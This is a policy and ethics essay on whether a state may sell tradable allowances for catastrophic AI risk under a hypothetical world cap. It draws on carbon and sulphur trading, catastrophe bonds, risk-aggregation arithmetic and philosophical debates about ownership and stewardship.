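# Whether a state may sell its citizens' exposure to catastrophic AI risk

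## How a state could come to hold AI risk allowances

An AI risk allowance would be a transferable permission to create a stated amount of risk to human life from artificial intelligence. No government or international body issues such allowances. The idea combines cap-and-trade, which Europe has used on a large scale since 2005 to control pollution, with proposals for a numerical ceiling on catastrophic AI risk, meaning the probability that AI causes mass death or the end of humanity over a stated period. If states agreed on a ceiling and divided it among themselves, a country with little AI industry could sell the share it did not need to a country or company at the forefront of AI development. The seller's citizens would still be exposed to the risk that the buyer created.

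### Cap-and-trade

The regulator sets a cap on the total pollution that firms in the scheme may emit in a year. It then issues allowances that add up to the cap, each permitting, say, a tonne of carbon dioxide, and fines any firm whose emissions exceed its allowances. Holders can trade their allowances. A factory that can cut a tonne cheaply does so and sells the spare allowance to a factory for which the same cut would cost more. The sale lowers the cost of staying under the cap without changing total pollution.

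When the European Union started its carbon market, regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed, as Christoph recounts in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026). Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent.

A regulator can auction the initial allowances or give them away. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) sets out the two usual formulas for giving them away. Under "grandfathering", a firm receives A = γH, where H is its past emissions and γ is a number below one. Under "benchmarking", it receives A = O × B × C, where O is its current output, B is a standard rate of emissions per unit of output, and C is a factor that the regulator adjusts for each firm. Both formulas favour existing producers. Allocating by population would do the reverse, turning countries without an AI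 industry into sellers.

Regulators have rarely used trading outside environmental and natural-resource law. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, lists tradable development rights, taxi licences, airport landing slots and liquor licences as isolated exceptions, and notes that few if any other proposals were adopted. A market in catastrophic risk would be very different from any of these exceptions.

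### When the capped quantity is a probability

Suppose the world capped the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a thousand each year and divided that cap among states by population. With about 8.2 billion people in the world, a country of 82 million would hold one percent of the total, which would permit it to create a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe per year. India would hold roughly four times as much as the United States. American developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, would probably start with too few allowances and have to seek more abroad.

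Risk allowances are harder to add up than carbon allowances. Two independent projects that each carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe have a combined chance of 19 percent, not 20, because a plain sum double-counts the 1 percent chance that both would cause one. For independent projects with risks p₁, p₂ and so on, the total is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which is very close to a plain sum when every p is tiny. If each project's risk were one in 100,000, a registry could add and subtract allowances without noticeable error. The assumption that the projects are independent is less safe. Two developers racing each other may both cut corners that neither would cut alone, and there is no obvious rule for deciding whose allowance should cover the extra risk.

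Measurement is a worse problem. An inspector can meter a chimney's emissions, but the probability of a catastrophe has to be estimated, and a year without one is compatible with a true risk of one in a million or one in ten. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming that companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards, the experts gave all 24 more than a 5 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome, and five of them more than 10 percent. These figures were within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms. The study counts this as broad consistency, but in a carbon market an error of that size could mean recording one tonne of emissions as ten.

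### The nearest proposals

The closest precedent is an informal proposal for "risk contracts", published online in 2016. It would treat the risk of destroying the world as governments treat carbon dioxide, letting anyone run a dangerous experiment if they first bought enough of a fixed risk budget from other holders. The worry was that many people acting separately might each accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the world for a large private gain. The suggested starting budget was 10⁻¹⁵ for each person then alive, or about seven chances in a million across some 7.4 billion people, and it would never refill. Individuals would hold the budget first and be paid for any part they sold. Sellers would also have to reduce the amount transferred to allow for the chance that the buyer would break the contract's terms.

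States had no part in the scheme. But a government that pooled its citizens' budgets would hold a share of a world cap equal to its country's share of the world population. This is one way a state could come to have allowances to sell.

Critics at the time doubted that anyone could measure risks so small. The author answered that an upper bound would be enough, since rocket engineers already calculate failure rates for components and use them to decide how many backups to fit. But such a bound covers only the failures the engineer has thought of. One critic cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its own models showed little risk, and added that people who trust a risk figure tend to take more of the risks it leaves out.

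Another objection concerned the bookkeeping. Someone who plays Russian roulette seven times with a six-chamber revolver, spinning the cylinder each time, uses up 7/6 of a budget if the risks are added, which is more than certainty, although the true chance of death is about 72 percent. The author's reply, that the discrepancy is negligible for small probabilities, holds at 10⁻¹⁵. It does not hold at the levels in the 2026 expert survey, where the lowest of the 24 figures is more than six thousand times the entire 2016 budget. (The survey asked about catastrophes in general and the budget covered the destruction of the world, so the comparison is a loose one.)

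Later proposals cap quantities that are easier to count. Christoph's would cap compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, which cloud providers already meter and bill. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the compute available for them, and auction tradable permits to developers. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer. A run of 100 units would need 80 permits at a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 at a multiplier of 1.5. The system would in effect cap risk if the multipliers tracked danger accurately, but nobody has multipliers that accurate, and Christoph warns that "compute is not harm".

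The auction revenue would pay for audit and evaluation capacity in countries that lack it. Poorer countries would therefore benefit from the permit sales, even though they never held the permits and had no power to withhold them from sale.

Bornstein and Bedi are concerned mainly with energy use and market access, and hardly discuss catastrophe. Under their proposal, a governing body would give companies free allowances of electrical power for inference, which means running finished models for users, but would not regulate training. Companies that compute efficiently would sell their spare allowances to less efficient rivals. This scheme would miss much of the catastrophic risk, because a model acquires most of its capabilities during training.

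The model is still useful for showing how trading changes an allowance holder's choices. A company chooses *x*, the number of operations it runs, to balance a performance loss of *x*⁻ᵏ against a running cost of *a* per operation. Without trading, the best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). When allowances trade at a price *b* per operation, it becomes *x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)), which is always smaller. With *k* = 1, an allowance price three times the running cost cuts computing by half. The number of allowances the company received for free doesn't affect its choice, because every operation uses up an allowance it could have sold. Similarly, once a market for AI risk allowances exists, a state that keeps one unused gives up whatever a buyer would have paid.

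The proposal that gives states the largest role is "Plan A", which Thomas Larsen and five co-authors published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China jointly slow the development of AI. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the plan, calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction in its announcement, *AI 2040*. Under the plan, as quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), countries cap their total production of robots and compute, and permits "are sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded". The national quota therefore belongs to the state, companies buy permits under it, and the public receives the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend".

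*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, reports that production may grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s (a standard AI chip), and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. The reviewer expects dividing the quotas between countries to be the hardest part to negotiate. A per-capita rule would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to quotas based on what each country already has, and the reviewer sees no natural compromise between the two.

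In *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, other countries join as observers with little or no real vote. They follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. The essay describes this as a nice gesture that the plan does not strictly need. If allowances under a cap on risk were divided by population, the same countries would be in a much stronger position, because the leading AI powers would have to buy allowances from them.

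These three schemes trade compute, electrical power and robots rather than risk itself, for the good reason that an inspector can count them.

### Numerical limits on AI risk today

Other dangerous industries limit risk to stated probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead. They apply certain safeguards once a model can do a certain dangerous thing, whatever the probability of harm. Many developers also measure "marginal" risk, the amount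 a new model adds to some baseline, which may be a competitor's latest model. A world cap would need a figure for absolute risk, but as the paper points out, absolute risk can rise across the whole industry without any single company registering it when developers measure only what each model adds.

The thresholds are also hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, that Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm, and that Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyberattack threshold. The paper tried to translate the companies' wording into a common unit, expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks times the chance of success times the damage per success. It gave an estimate for cyberattacks, using parameter values chosen for illustration, but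 found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), but this definition sets no limit on how probable such a harm may be.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a numerical ceiling suggested by the AI Futures Project, which would limit the existential risk that each frontier company may incur to, for example, 1 percent a month, as judged by third-party assessors. That limit is generous, since a company that stayed at it all year would run a risk of about 11 percent, and five such companies would together run a risk of about 45 percent if their risks were independent. Because the ceiling applies to each company separately, the total also rises with every new entrant.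 To turn it into a cap that states could share out, somebody would have to choose a fixed total for the world.

As of early December 2026, no binding international cap on catastrophic AI risk exists. World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination in September. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and pressed for practical solutions. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) called for an outright ban, which would leave no allowances to allocate or sell. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the leading laboratories agree on shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities (Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026). The limits would loosen as confidence in safety methods grew.

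The market in AI risk allowances therefore remains hypothetical, and may stay so because the risk is hard to measure. The moral question does not depend on measurement, however. If the cap existed and a government sold its country's share, one issue would be what it had sold, because a permission to create danger can change hands while the same people remain exposed to the danger. Another would be whether such a danger may have a price at all. Some critics object even to pollution trading because they think it removes the stigma from doing harm. A third would be whether the government could consent to the sale, whether each citizen would have to, or whether conceivably no one could, since people in every other country would face the same risk without having been asked.

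## What changes hands in a sale, and who bears the danger

A government that sells its AI risk allowance transfers only a permission, which is a registry entry that lets the holder create a stated amount of risk. Its citizens still face the physical chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and they also bear the financial loss if one occurs, unless the contract adds some form of insurance. Critics would probably say that the government had sold its citizens' exposure to catastrophe, but that phrase doesn't distinguish the permission from the physical danger and the financial loss.

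In American sulphur trading, companies buy and sell only permission to emit. Tietenberg (2003), in *The Tradable-Permits Approach to Protecting the Commons*, quotes the Clean Air Act's definition of an allowance as "a limited authorization to emit sulfur dioxide", which the Act says is not a property right. A power company that buys an allowance can burn more coal without paying a penalty, but it acquires no sulphur and no right over the people who breathe the emissions.

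The buyer of an AI risk allowance could likewise run a project that the cap would otherwise forbid. The seller would give up the option of running such a project itself and the option of holding the allowance unused so that nobody could run one. The value of that second option depends on what would have happened to the allowance without the sale.

### Where the danger ends up

Some trades move danger from one group of people to another. Whether a trade does this depends on how the hazard spreads, which the parties cannot change by contract.

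| What changes hands | Who gets the money | Who is in danger afterwards | How the harm arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit for a local air pollutant | The seller, who pollutes less | People near the buyer | Gradually, as illness |
| Toxic waste | The host, who takes the waste | People near the dump | Locally, often over years |
| Carbon allowance | The seller, who emits less | Everyone, unevenly | In many separate events over decades |
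| AI risk allowance | The selling state | Everyone | All at once or not at all |

When a factory sells a permit for a local pollutant, its neighbours get cleaner air and the buyer's neighbours get dirtier air, usually without any share of the money. Regulators have tried to limit this. As Tietenberg describes, the Los Angeles programme for nitrogen and sulphur oxides restricted where firms could trade. The national sulphur programme let firms trade freely but required them to meet air-quality standards wherever they used the permits.

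A country that is paid to accept toxic waste receives both the money and the danger. A state that sold AI risk allowances would likewise be paid while its citizens faced a hazard. But exporting waste makes the exporter's citizens safer, whereas the citizens of a state that bought an AI risk allowance would face the same chance of extinction from the project as the seller's citizens.

Carbon allowances are the closer comparison. Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so a country that sells carbon allowances takes money for emissions that will warm its own territory. Countries therefore already accept payment for a danger that their own people still face. If selling AI risk allowances is worse, it must be for some other reason.

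One possible difference between carbon emissions and catastrophic AI risk is how correlated the harms are. A tonne of carbon dioxide adds slightly to many floods, heatwaves and failed harvests, which strike different places in different years, so people who escape one can help those who do not. Insurers worry about the opposite pattern, accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the risk that a single event produces claims across an insurer's whole portfolio, including policies that had looked independent. Human extinction is the extreme case, because there would be no unaffected region to send help.

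The other candidate is irreversibility. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this with two competing AI firms whose profits both end permanently if there is a disaster. Carbon damage can also last a very long time, but a regulator can make a firm that has emitted too much emit less later. The American sulphur programme fined such firms and deducted the excess from their future allowances. An AI regulator could do the same to a developer that had taken too much risk without causing a disaster, but after an extinction there would be no future allowances to deduct.

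Economic models give only limited support to the hope that a buyer would be careful because it would die in a catastrophe too. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals racing to deploy a very powerful AI. If one waits, the other may deploy and cause the same catastrophe. The loss from catastrophe therefore appears on both sides of the choice between deploying and waiting, and it cancels out, however large it is. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab weighs only its own share of the hazard its speed adds. With three labs and an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe when they race, a common rule on research effort would cut the chance to about 4 percent.

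Tan's result depends on the race being already under way and the runner-up getting almost nothing. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the choice before a race begins and found that cooperation could be stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeded the advantage of being first. An enforced cap might bring the world closer to that situation, because a rival without allowances could not lawfully race. A seller would still be unwise to count on the buyer's fear of death as a safeguard.

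### Moving the loss without the danger

Financial markets can transfer the financial loss from a disaster without transferring the danger itself. Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money and earn a high return, but if a specified disaster occurs, they forfeit some or all of that money to the bond's sponsor.

The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes how Jamaica uses catastrophe bonds. Payouts depend on a storm's path and central pressure, which can be measured quickly, rather than on a damage assessment. Hurricane Melissa hit the island in October 2025 and triggered the full $150 million payout from the bond then in force. The World Bank (2025) and the Inter-American Development Bank put the physical damage at $8.8 billion, or 41 percent of Jamaica's annual output, so the bond covered less than 2 percent of the damage. The storm also killed 45 people, according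 to Global Finance's *Hurricane Melissa Devastation Saddles Jamaica With Multi-Billion-Dollar Bill*. The bond could not have saved any of them, but building works could have. The World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025) reports that better drainage helped protect Old Harbour, which has a long history of flooding.

Jamaica took out a new $200 million bond in May 2026. Investors receive a margin of 6.75 percent a year against an expected loss of 2.48 percent. The chance of a storm strong enough to trigger a payout is 3.86 percent a year, with or without the bond. Jamaica is paying to transfer part of a loss, whereas a state that sold an AI risk allowance would receive money without transferring any of its own.

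AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. Developers would sponsor them and pay investors 10 to 14 percent a year, assuming an annual expected loss of 2 percent. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could hold $350 million to $500 million for victims, or at most about six cents for each person alive. Each developer's payments would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices, so the scheme might reduce the danger somewhat by making carelessness expensive. But a regulator could get the same benefit without a bond by charging developers a fee tied to the index.

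Trout and colleagues are cautious about such bonds. Somebody would still have to do the costly work of assessing the risk, and developers know far more about it than investors do. Even in the cyber insurance market, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, reported in September that there had been no new cyber catastrophe bonds of the usual privately placed kind so far that year, and described AI risk as a future factor for the market.

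None of this helps with extinction, after which nobody could pay a claim or collect one. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) puts the limit of commercial cover at around $20 billion and calls existential risks "obviously (commercially) uninsurable". Trout points out that a government could still charge developers a premium for creating such risks, but it would be a tax on risk-taking rather than insurance. The price of an AI risk allowance is somewhat like that premium, in that the seller's citizens would have to receive it in advance and it would be of lasting use to them only if the catastrophe never came.

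A treaty could require buyers to insure the seller's population against catastrophes that leave survivors. This would improve the terms of the sale, but it would not change anyone's chance of being killed unless the insurer also forced the buyer to be more careful.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world caps the risk of human extinction from AI at one in 1,000 per decade and divides the cap among states by population. The world has 8 billion people and the selling state has 100 million, so the state holds one eightieth of the cap, or a risk of one in 80,000. A developer buys the whole share and uses it on a project that would kill everyone if it failed.

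Expected deaths are the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill:

- in the selling state, 0.0000125 × 100 million = 1,250
- in the whole world, 0.0000125 × 8 billion = 100,000

The other 98,750 expected deaths are in other countries. Of every 80 people the project endangers, 79 live outside the selling state, and their governments may have had no say in the sale.

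The figure of 1,250 deaths is an average over possible outcomes, none of which has 1,250 deaths. A government that approves thousands of slightly dangerous roads can expect roughly the predicted number of deaths and can compensate the families. This project has a 1 in 80,000 chance of killing all 100 million citizens along with everyone else, and otherwise it kills nobody.

How much of the danger falls on the seller's own citizens depends on the size of the country. If a state has a fraction *f* of the world's *N* people and the cap is *C*, its share is *fC*. Using that share creates *fCN* expected deaths worldwide, of which *f*²*CN* are at home. A state of one million people would hold 1/8,000 of the cap, and selling it would create 1,000 expected deaths worldwide but only one-eighth of an expected death at home. A small country that considered only its own citizens would therefore have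 very little reason to refuse a good price.

Refusing the sale would not make the citizens of the larger state much safer either. If holders use all the other shares, each citizen's risk over the decade falls from 0.001 to 0.0009875, a reduction of one eightieth. The remaining 79 shares still account for 98,750 expected deaths in the selling state. Its government could truthfully tell voters that nearly all the danger they face comes from shares it never owned. Every other government could say much the same, even though the shares together make up the whole danger.

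The ratio of 79 to 80 assumes that a catastrophe would strike all countries equally. If it killed a tenth of the people in every country, the expected deaths would fall to a tenth, but the ratio would stay the same. If it struck mainly the buyer's country, for example by disabling hospitals and power grids there, the sale would be more like trade in a local pollutant, and the seller's citizens would be safer with the project elsewhere.

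### Why small risks nearly add

The example adds 80 shares of 0.0000125 to get a total risk of 0.001. As with the two 10 percent projects described earlier, this sum double-counts the chance that more than one project would cause a catastrophe. For two independent projects, that chance is the product of their risks, which is tiny when both are small. Across all pairs of the 80 shares, the overlaps total about 0.0000005, so the true risk is about 0.0009995, and adding overstates it by one part in 2,000. If all the other shares are in use, the last one adds about 1,249 expected deaths in the selling state instead of 1,250, because there is a small chance that another project would already have killed those people.

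An error that small partly answers the commenter on the 2016 proposal *Risk Contracts* who used Russian roulette to object to subtracting risks from a budget. The commenter also made the subtler point that people could cheat by redefining their actions, since seven pulls of the trigger use up more of the budget when counted as seven events than as one.

A registry could remove both problems by recording cumulative hazard instead of probability. Gan uses the relation P = 1 − e⁻ᴴ, where H is the hazard added up over time, so H = −ln(1 − P). The hazards of independent risks add exactly, whatever their size. One pull of the trigger has a hazard of about 0.182, and seven pulls have a hazard of 1.276, whether the registry enters them separately or together. For a share of 0.0000125, the hazard and the probability agree to about five significant figures, so the simpler method would be enough.

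Adding up the risks of separate projects is also safe when those risks are correlated. The chance that at least one of two projects fails can never exceed the sum of their separate risks, provided the separate figures are right and cover all the danger. If both projects would fail for the same reason, the chance is lower than the sum. *Risk Contracts* therefore allowed simple subtraction unless the correlation was very high, in which case subtracting would be too strict.

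That proviso is the main weakness. Two AI systems might cause harm together that neither would cause alone, and separate assessments could miss it. A similar problem arises within a single system in *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI risk that sets separate risk budgets for the data, the hardware and the model. Staying within the combined budget guarantees that the whole system is within its risk limit only if the budget also covers any risk the separate figures omit. A world registry would need a similar allowance for omitted risk, and nobody knows how large it should be.

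Another objection in the thread was that a risk budget should replenish, because a person who takes a risk on Friday and is unharmed on Saturday has a whole future ahead again. The proposer replied that the budget measures how much of the future a person has put at stake, weighted by probability, and that surviving does not restore the budget.

A cap that applies per decade is consistent with the commenter's position, since it resets every ten years. That seems reasonable for a treaty, because each generation has to decide about the risks still in front of it. But such a cap does not limit the total risk. A risk of one in 1,000 per decade comes to about 1 percent over a century, 9.5 percent over a thousand years and 63 percent over ten thousand. States that agreed to the cap would be accepting a rate of risk, and could keep the total low only by tightening the cap later.

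### What would have happened without the sale

Describing the sale as the cause of 100,000 expected deaths assumes that nobody would have used the share otherwise. That may be false.

If the state would otherwise have used the allowance for its own project, the sale does not change the total risk, because the buyer's project replaces the seller's and carries the same permitted risk. This is the ordinary case in textbook accounts of cap-and-trade. The total stays the same only if the seller then restrains its own developers. Tietenberg warned that countries with weak enforcement could sell carbon permits to countries with strong enforcement, where firms would use them, while the sellers' own emissions continued.

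If the share would otherwise have gone unused, the sale raises the total risk by the full 0.0000125. In carbon trading, such unused shares are called "hot air". The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, based national quotas on 1990 emissions. Because the Russian and Ukrainian economies shrank after 1990, both countries had spare allowances without making any effort to cut emissions. Selling these allowances let other countries emit more than they otherwise could have.

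Dividing an AI cap by population would create hot air on a much larger scale. The United States and China have a little over a fifth of the world's people. If only those two countries ran frontier AI projects and nobody could trade, they would use about a fifth of the permitted risk. Allowing trade could then raise the risk four- or fivefold without breaking the cap.

Without trading, however, a cap might never have been agreed, or might have been looser. Tietenberg found that in the American programmes for acid rain and leaded petrol, and in the Los Angeles programme, negotiators used the savings from trading to secure stricter limits. But regulators have often issued too many permits at the start to win support. The Dutch quota for phosphate pollution, for example, was 10 to 25 percent too generous. For AI, the leading powers would know in advance that they had to buy most of their allowances,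 and might press for a high cap to keep the price down.

Alternatively, the treaty might return unsold shares to an administrator, who would reissue them to the highest bidder. The same project would then go ahead, with the same danger to everyone, whether or not the state sold its shares. The sale would only decide who gets the money, so a state that refused to sell on its citizens' behalf would leave them somewhat poorer without making them any safer.

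Many real cases would fall in between. If *q* is the chance that somebody would have used the share anyway, the sale adds (1 − *q*) × 0.0000125 to the total risk. If *q* is 90 percent, that means 10,000 expected deaths worldwide, 125 of them in the selling state. A government could estimate *q* only roughly and would have a motive to overestimate it.

Market rules also affect *q*. Under the American sulphur programme, holders can bank unused allowances for later years. If states could bank AI risk allowances, holding one back might only postpone its use, and two decades' worth of risk could fall in the same decade. To prevent that, a state would have to cancel its share permanently, as environmental groups do when they buy and retire sulphur allowances.

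Even cancelling a share would achieve little while other states had idle shares for sale, because the buyer could go to the next seller, perhaps at a slightly higher price. The total would fall only once buyers ran out of willing sellers. Twenty states the size of the one in the example could take a quarter of the cap out of use by cancelling their shares, but each would give up its revenue for a benefit that went mostly to people elsewhere.

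## Whether the thing sold is the state's to sell or has a price at all

A government could know exactly how much danger a sale would add and still have no right to make it. Critics of pollution trading have long made this kind of objection. Goodin (1994), in *Selling Environmental Indulgences*, compared permission to pollute with the indulgences of the medieval Church, which sold wealthy believers forgiveness for their sins. Some of Goodin's objections are about blame and punishment. Two others are that the seller doesn't own what is being sold and that nobody can sensibly exchange it for money.

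### The ownership argument

Goodin opens *Selling Environmental Indulgences* with the economists' diagnosis of pollution. Nobody owns clean air or the climate, so nobody can charge for using them, and people use too much. Economists conclude that governments should make polluters pay. Goodin draws the opposite lesson, that governments have nothing to sell. Dirix, Peeters and Sterckx (2016), in *Emissions trading ethics*, set out his reasoning, which comes down to this:

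1. A seller may sell only what belongs to it.
2. The atmosphere's capacity to absorb pollution belongs to everyone in common, or to no one.
3. A government that sells permission to pollute sells part of that capacity.
4. Therefore the government sells something that is not its to sell.

Goodin thinks that calling the government a steward of the atmosphere makes the sale of pollution rights harder to defend, because a steward has a duty to protect the atmosphere and this one is taking money to let others destroy it. Beder (1996), in *Ethics of Tradeable Pollution Rights*, compares the sale to the Church selling God's forgiveness, which it had no right to sell either.

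In *Carbon Trading*, Caney and Hepburn (2011) reject the third premise. They describe an allowance as a right to use some of the atmosphere's capacity for a limited time, which doesn't change who owns the atmosphere. In *Cosmopolitanism, climate change, and greenhouse emissions trading*, Page (2011) compares this to renting a flat, which the landlord still owns. The legal term is usufruct, a right to use someone else's property and keep what it yields. Page adds that pollution falls if a holder destroys an allowance, which would be odd if the allowance were a piece of the atmosphere.

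Much of this carries over to AI. A developer that bought an AI risk allowance would not own anybody's life, and the permission would expire. The comparison with renting still holds when there is a small chance of total destruction. A tenant may light a gas stove, which carries a minute risk of burning the building down, and nobody thinks this makes the tenant its owner. So the possibility that an AI project would end all later use does not by itself turn a right to use into ownership.

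If the building does burn, a landlord can claim on the insurance, rebuild and find another tenant. Caney and Hepburn rely on something like this recovery, because they treat a carbon allowance as temporary in two ways. The permission expires, and the gas eventually leaves the atmosphere, though very slowly. An AI risk allowance is certain to be temporary only in the first way, since in the earlier example there is a one-in-80,000 chance that the effects are permanent. Roman law, where the usufruct originated, required the holder to preserve the substance of the property, whereas a developer could promise only that it would very probably do so.

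Page also replies that a cap protects the thing it rations. If a carbon cap prevents dangerous climate change, nobody has lost any property, and if it doesn't, people should complain about that failure and not about theft. This reply works much less well for AI, because a cap of one in 1,000 per decade permits a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction. Developers could obey every rule and still kill everyone, and the victims' complaint would be about what the cap allowed. Carbon caps have some of the same weakness, since Page says only that keeping greenhouse gases below 500 parts per million gives a reasonable chance of limiting warming to two degrees. But governments can tighten a carbon cap as they watch the temperature rise, whereas the first clear sign that an AI cap was too loose might be the catastrophe.

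Page also doubts that critics of carbon trading can name the victims of the supposed theft or say what they have lost. With AI, the victims would be the people killed, and they would have lost their lives. Philosophers disagree about who owns the atmosphere, but hardly anyone thinks that a person's life belongs to the government or to a software company.

The ownership argument is therefore stronger for AI risk than for carbon, but it is an argument against issuing allowances at all, not specifically against selling them. Caney and Hepburn point out that it applies to any system that hands out rights to use the atmosphere, whether or not holders can trade them. If no government may authorise a one-in-80,000 chance of killing everyone, then a state that uses its own allowance does the same wrong as a state that sells one, and the states that created the allowances by treaty had already done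 it. Someone who objects only to the sale has to explain why a government may accept the risk for its people but may not take money for it.

Opposing the whole system also has a drawback, because without a cap developers could create as much risk as they liked. A defender could say that the treaty gives nobody a moral right to endanger others and only exempts risks below a certain level from punishment, much as a speed limit doesn't give drivers a right to endanger pedestrians. Goodin's work leaves room for something like this view. *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing* (Heutel and Kelleher 2024), a survey by an economist and a philosopher, reports his distinction between pollution that is "actually right" and pollution that is "merely all right" given the other things a society needs. On that reading, the selling state transfers only an exemption from a penalty, which a government can plausibly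 own.

The case for granting any exemptions is weaker for AI, though. Caney and Hepburn defend use rights partly because people need them for food, water, land and infrastructure, and an immediate ban on all carbon emissions would kill a great many people. People could still eat and heat their homes under an immediate ban on frontier AI, but it would delay medical discoveries and other benefits, and many people might die as a result. A defender of AI risk allowances therefore has to appeal to those expected benefits rather than to subsistence.

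### Who should get the money

Page argues that if everyone owns the atmosphere together, the benefits of trading should go to everyone, for example through spending on climate adaptation or poverty reduction. The same principle would count against a state keeping all the proceeds from selling an AI risk allowance, since most of the people endangered live elsewhere.

Dividing the allowances by population partly solves this. If every state sold its whole share at the same price, each would receive the same amount per citizen, as if humanity had sold all the allowances and split the proceeds equally. But if one state sells its share and another leaves its share unused, the second state's citizens face the buyer's risk and get nothing for it. Their chance to sell makes this somewhat fairer, but less so if they held back to make the world safer, because the seller would then have profited from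 a danger that they gave up money to reduce.

### Stewardship and a cap that never falls

Caney and Hepburn also reply to the charge that governments betray their duty as stewards. They argue that emissions trading limits the use of a resource that people would otherwise overuse, so a conscientious steward could support it. Dirix and colleagues agree, and stress that the number of carbon allowances falls every year. The economist Jonathan Aldred objects, as Dirix and colleagues report, that every tonne emitted does some damage, so defenders of trading must be weighing that damage against the benefits. Aldred thinks a steward should treat such benefits as secondary and, on a strict view, refuse to weigh them against the damage at all.

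Dirix and colleagues rely on a cap that falls. An AI cap that reset every decade at one in 1,000 would never fall, so the total risk would keep growing towards certainty. If the cap halved every decade, the total would be 0.001 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so the risk for all time would stay below one in 500. A steward for future generations could defend the halving cap far more easily than the constant one, whether or not states may trade.

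Aldred's point about damage is harder to apply to AI than to carbon, because a tonne of carbon dioxide always adds to the total, while an AI project that goes well may damage nothing. The absence of damage doesn't excuse the steward, since a guardian who lets a child play on a railway line has failed in the duty whether or not a train comes. But guardians also drive children to school, which few people would call a betrayal, so the duty seems to allow small risks that benefit the child. A government acting as a steward could then sell an allowance if the risk was small enough and its people, including those not yet born, gained enough from the sale. A strict steward in Aldred's sense would disagree, but would also have to object to many roads, because they put people at risk too.

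### Money that nobody could spend

Goodin's other argument is about the seller's side of the bargain. As Dirix and colleagues describe it, emissions trading lets people exchange the environment for cash when they need the environment in order to use the cash. Step by step:

1. Money is useful only to people who have what they need to live and to enjoy it.
2. The environment supplies some of those things.
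3. People who sell permission to destroy the environment give those things up for money.
4. Therefore they receive money that they cannot use, and the exchange makes no sense.

This argument proves little against an ordinary carbon sale. A country that sells one allowance still has breathable air, and the cap is meant to keep total damage below the point where money becomes useless. The argument works against selling the whole atmosphere, which no carbon market does. It seems stronger against selling AI risk, because the activity permitted by any single allowance might destroy everything.

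Hazard pay is a good test of Goodin's argument, because wages are also worthless to a worker who dies. Suppose a diver with no family takes $1,000 for a job with a one-in-80,000 chance of death. That risk reduces the expected value of the payment to the diver by only about a cent, to $999.99. The diver has good reason to worry about dying, but almost none to worry about wasting the wages. If Goodin's argument ruled out every trade that might leave the seller unable to spend the money, it would also rule out this job, which seems wrong.

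Goodin's argument that no sum of money makes sense does hold when the risk is high. Let *u* be the value to someone of their present life and *U* the value of the best life that money could buy them, and count death as zero. A person with no heirs gains from accepting a risk *p* only if (1 − *p*)*U* is greater than *u*, so they should refuse any risk above 1 − *u*/*U*, however much a buyer offers. If unlimited money would make their life 10 percent better, the limit is about 9 percent. A world cap of one in 1,000 is far below that, but under the AI Futures Project's suggested ceiling of 1 percent a month for each company, even one company at the ceiling would pass 9 percent within a year.

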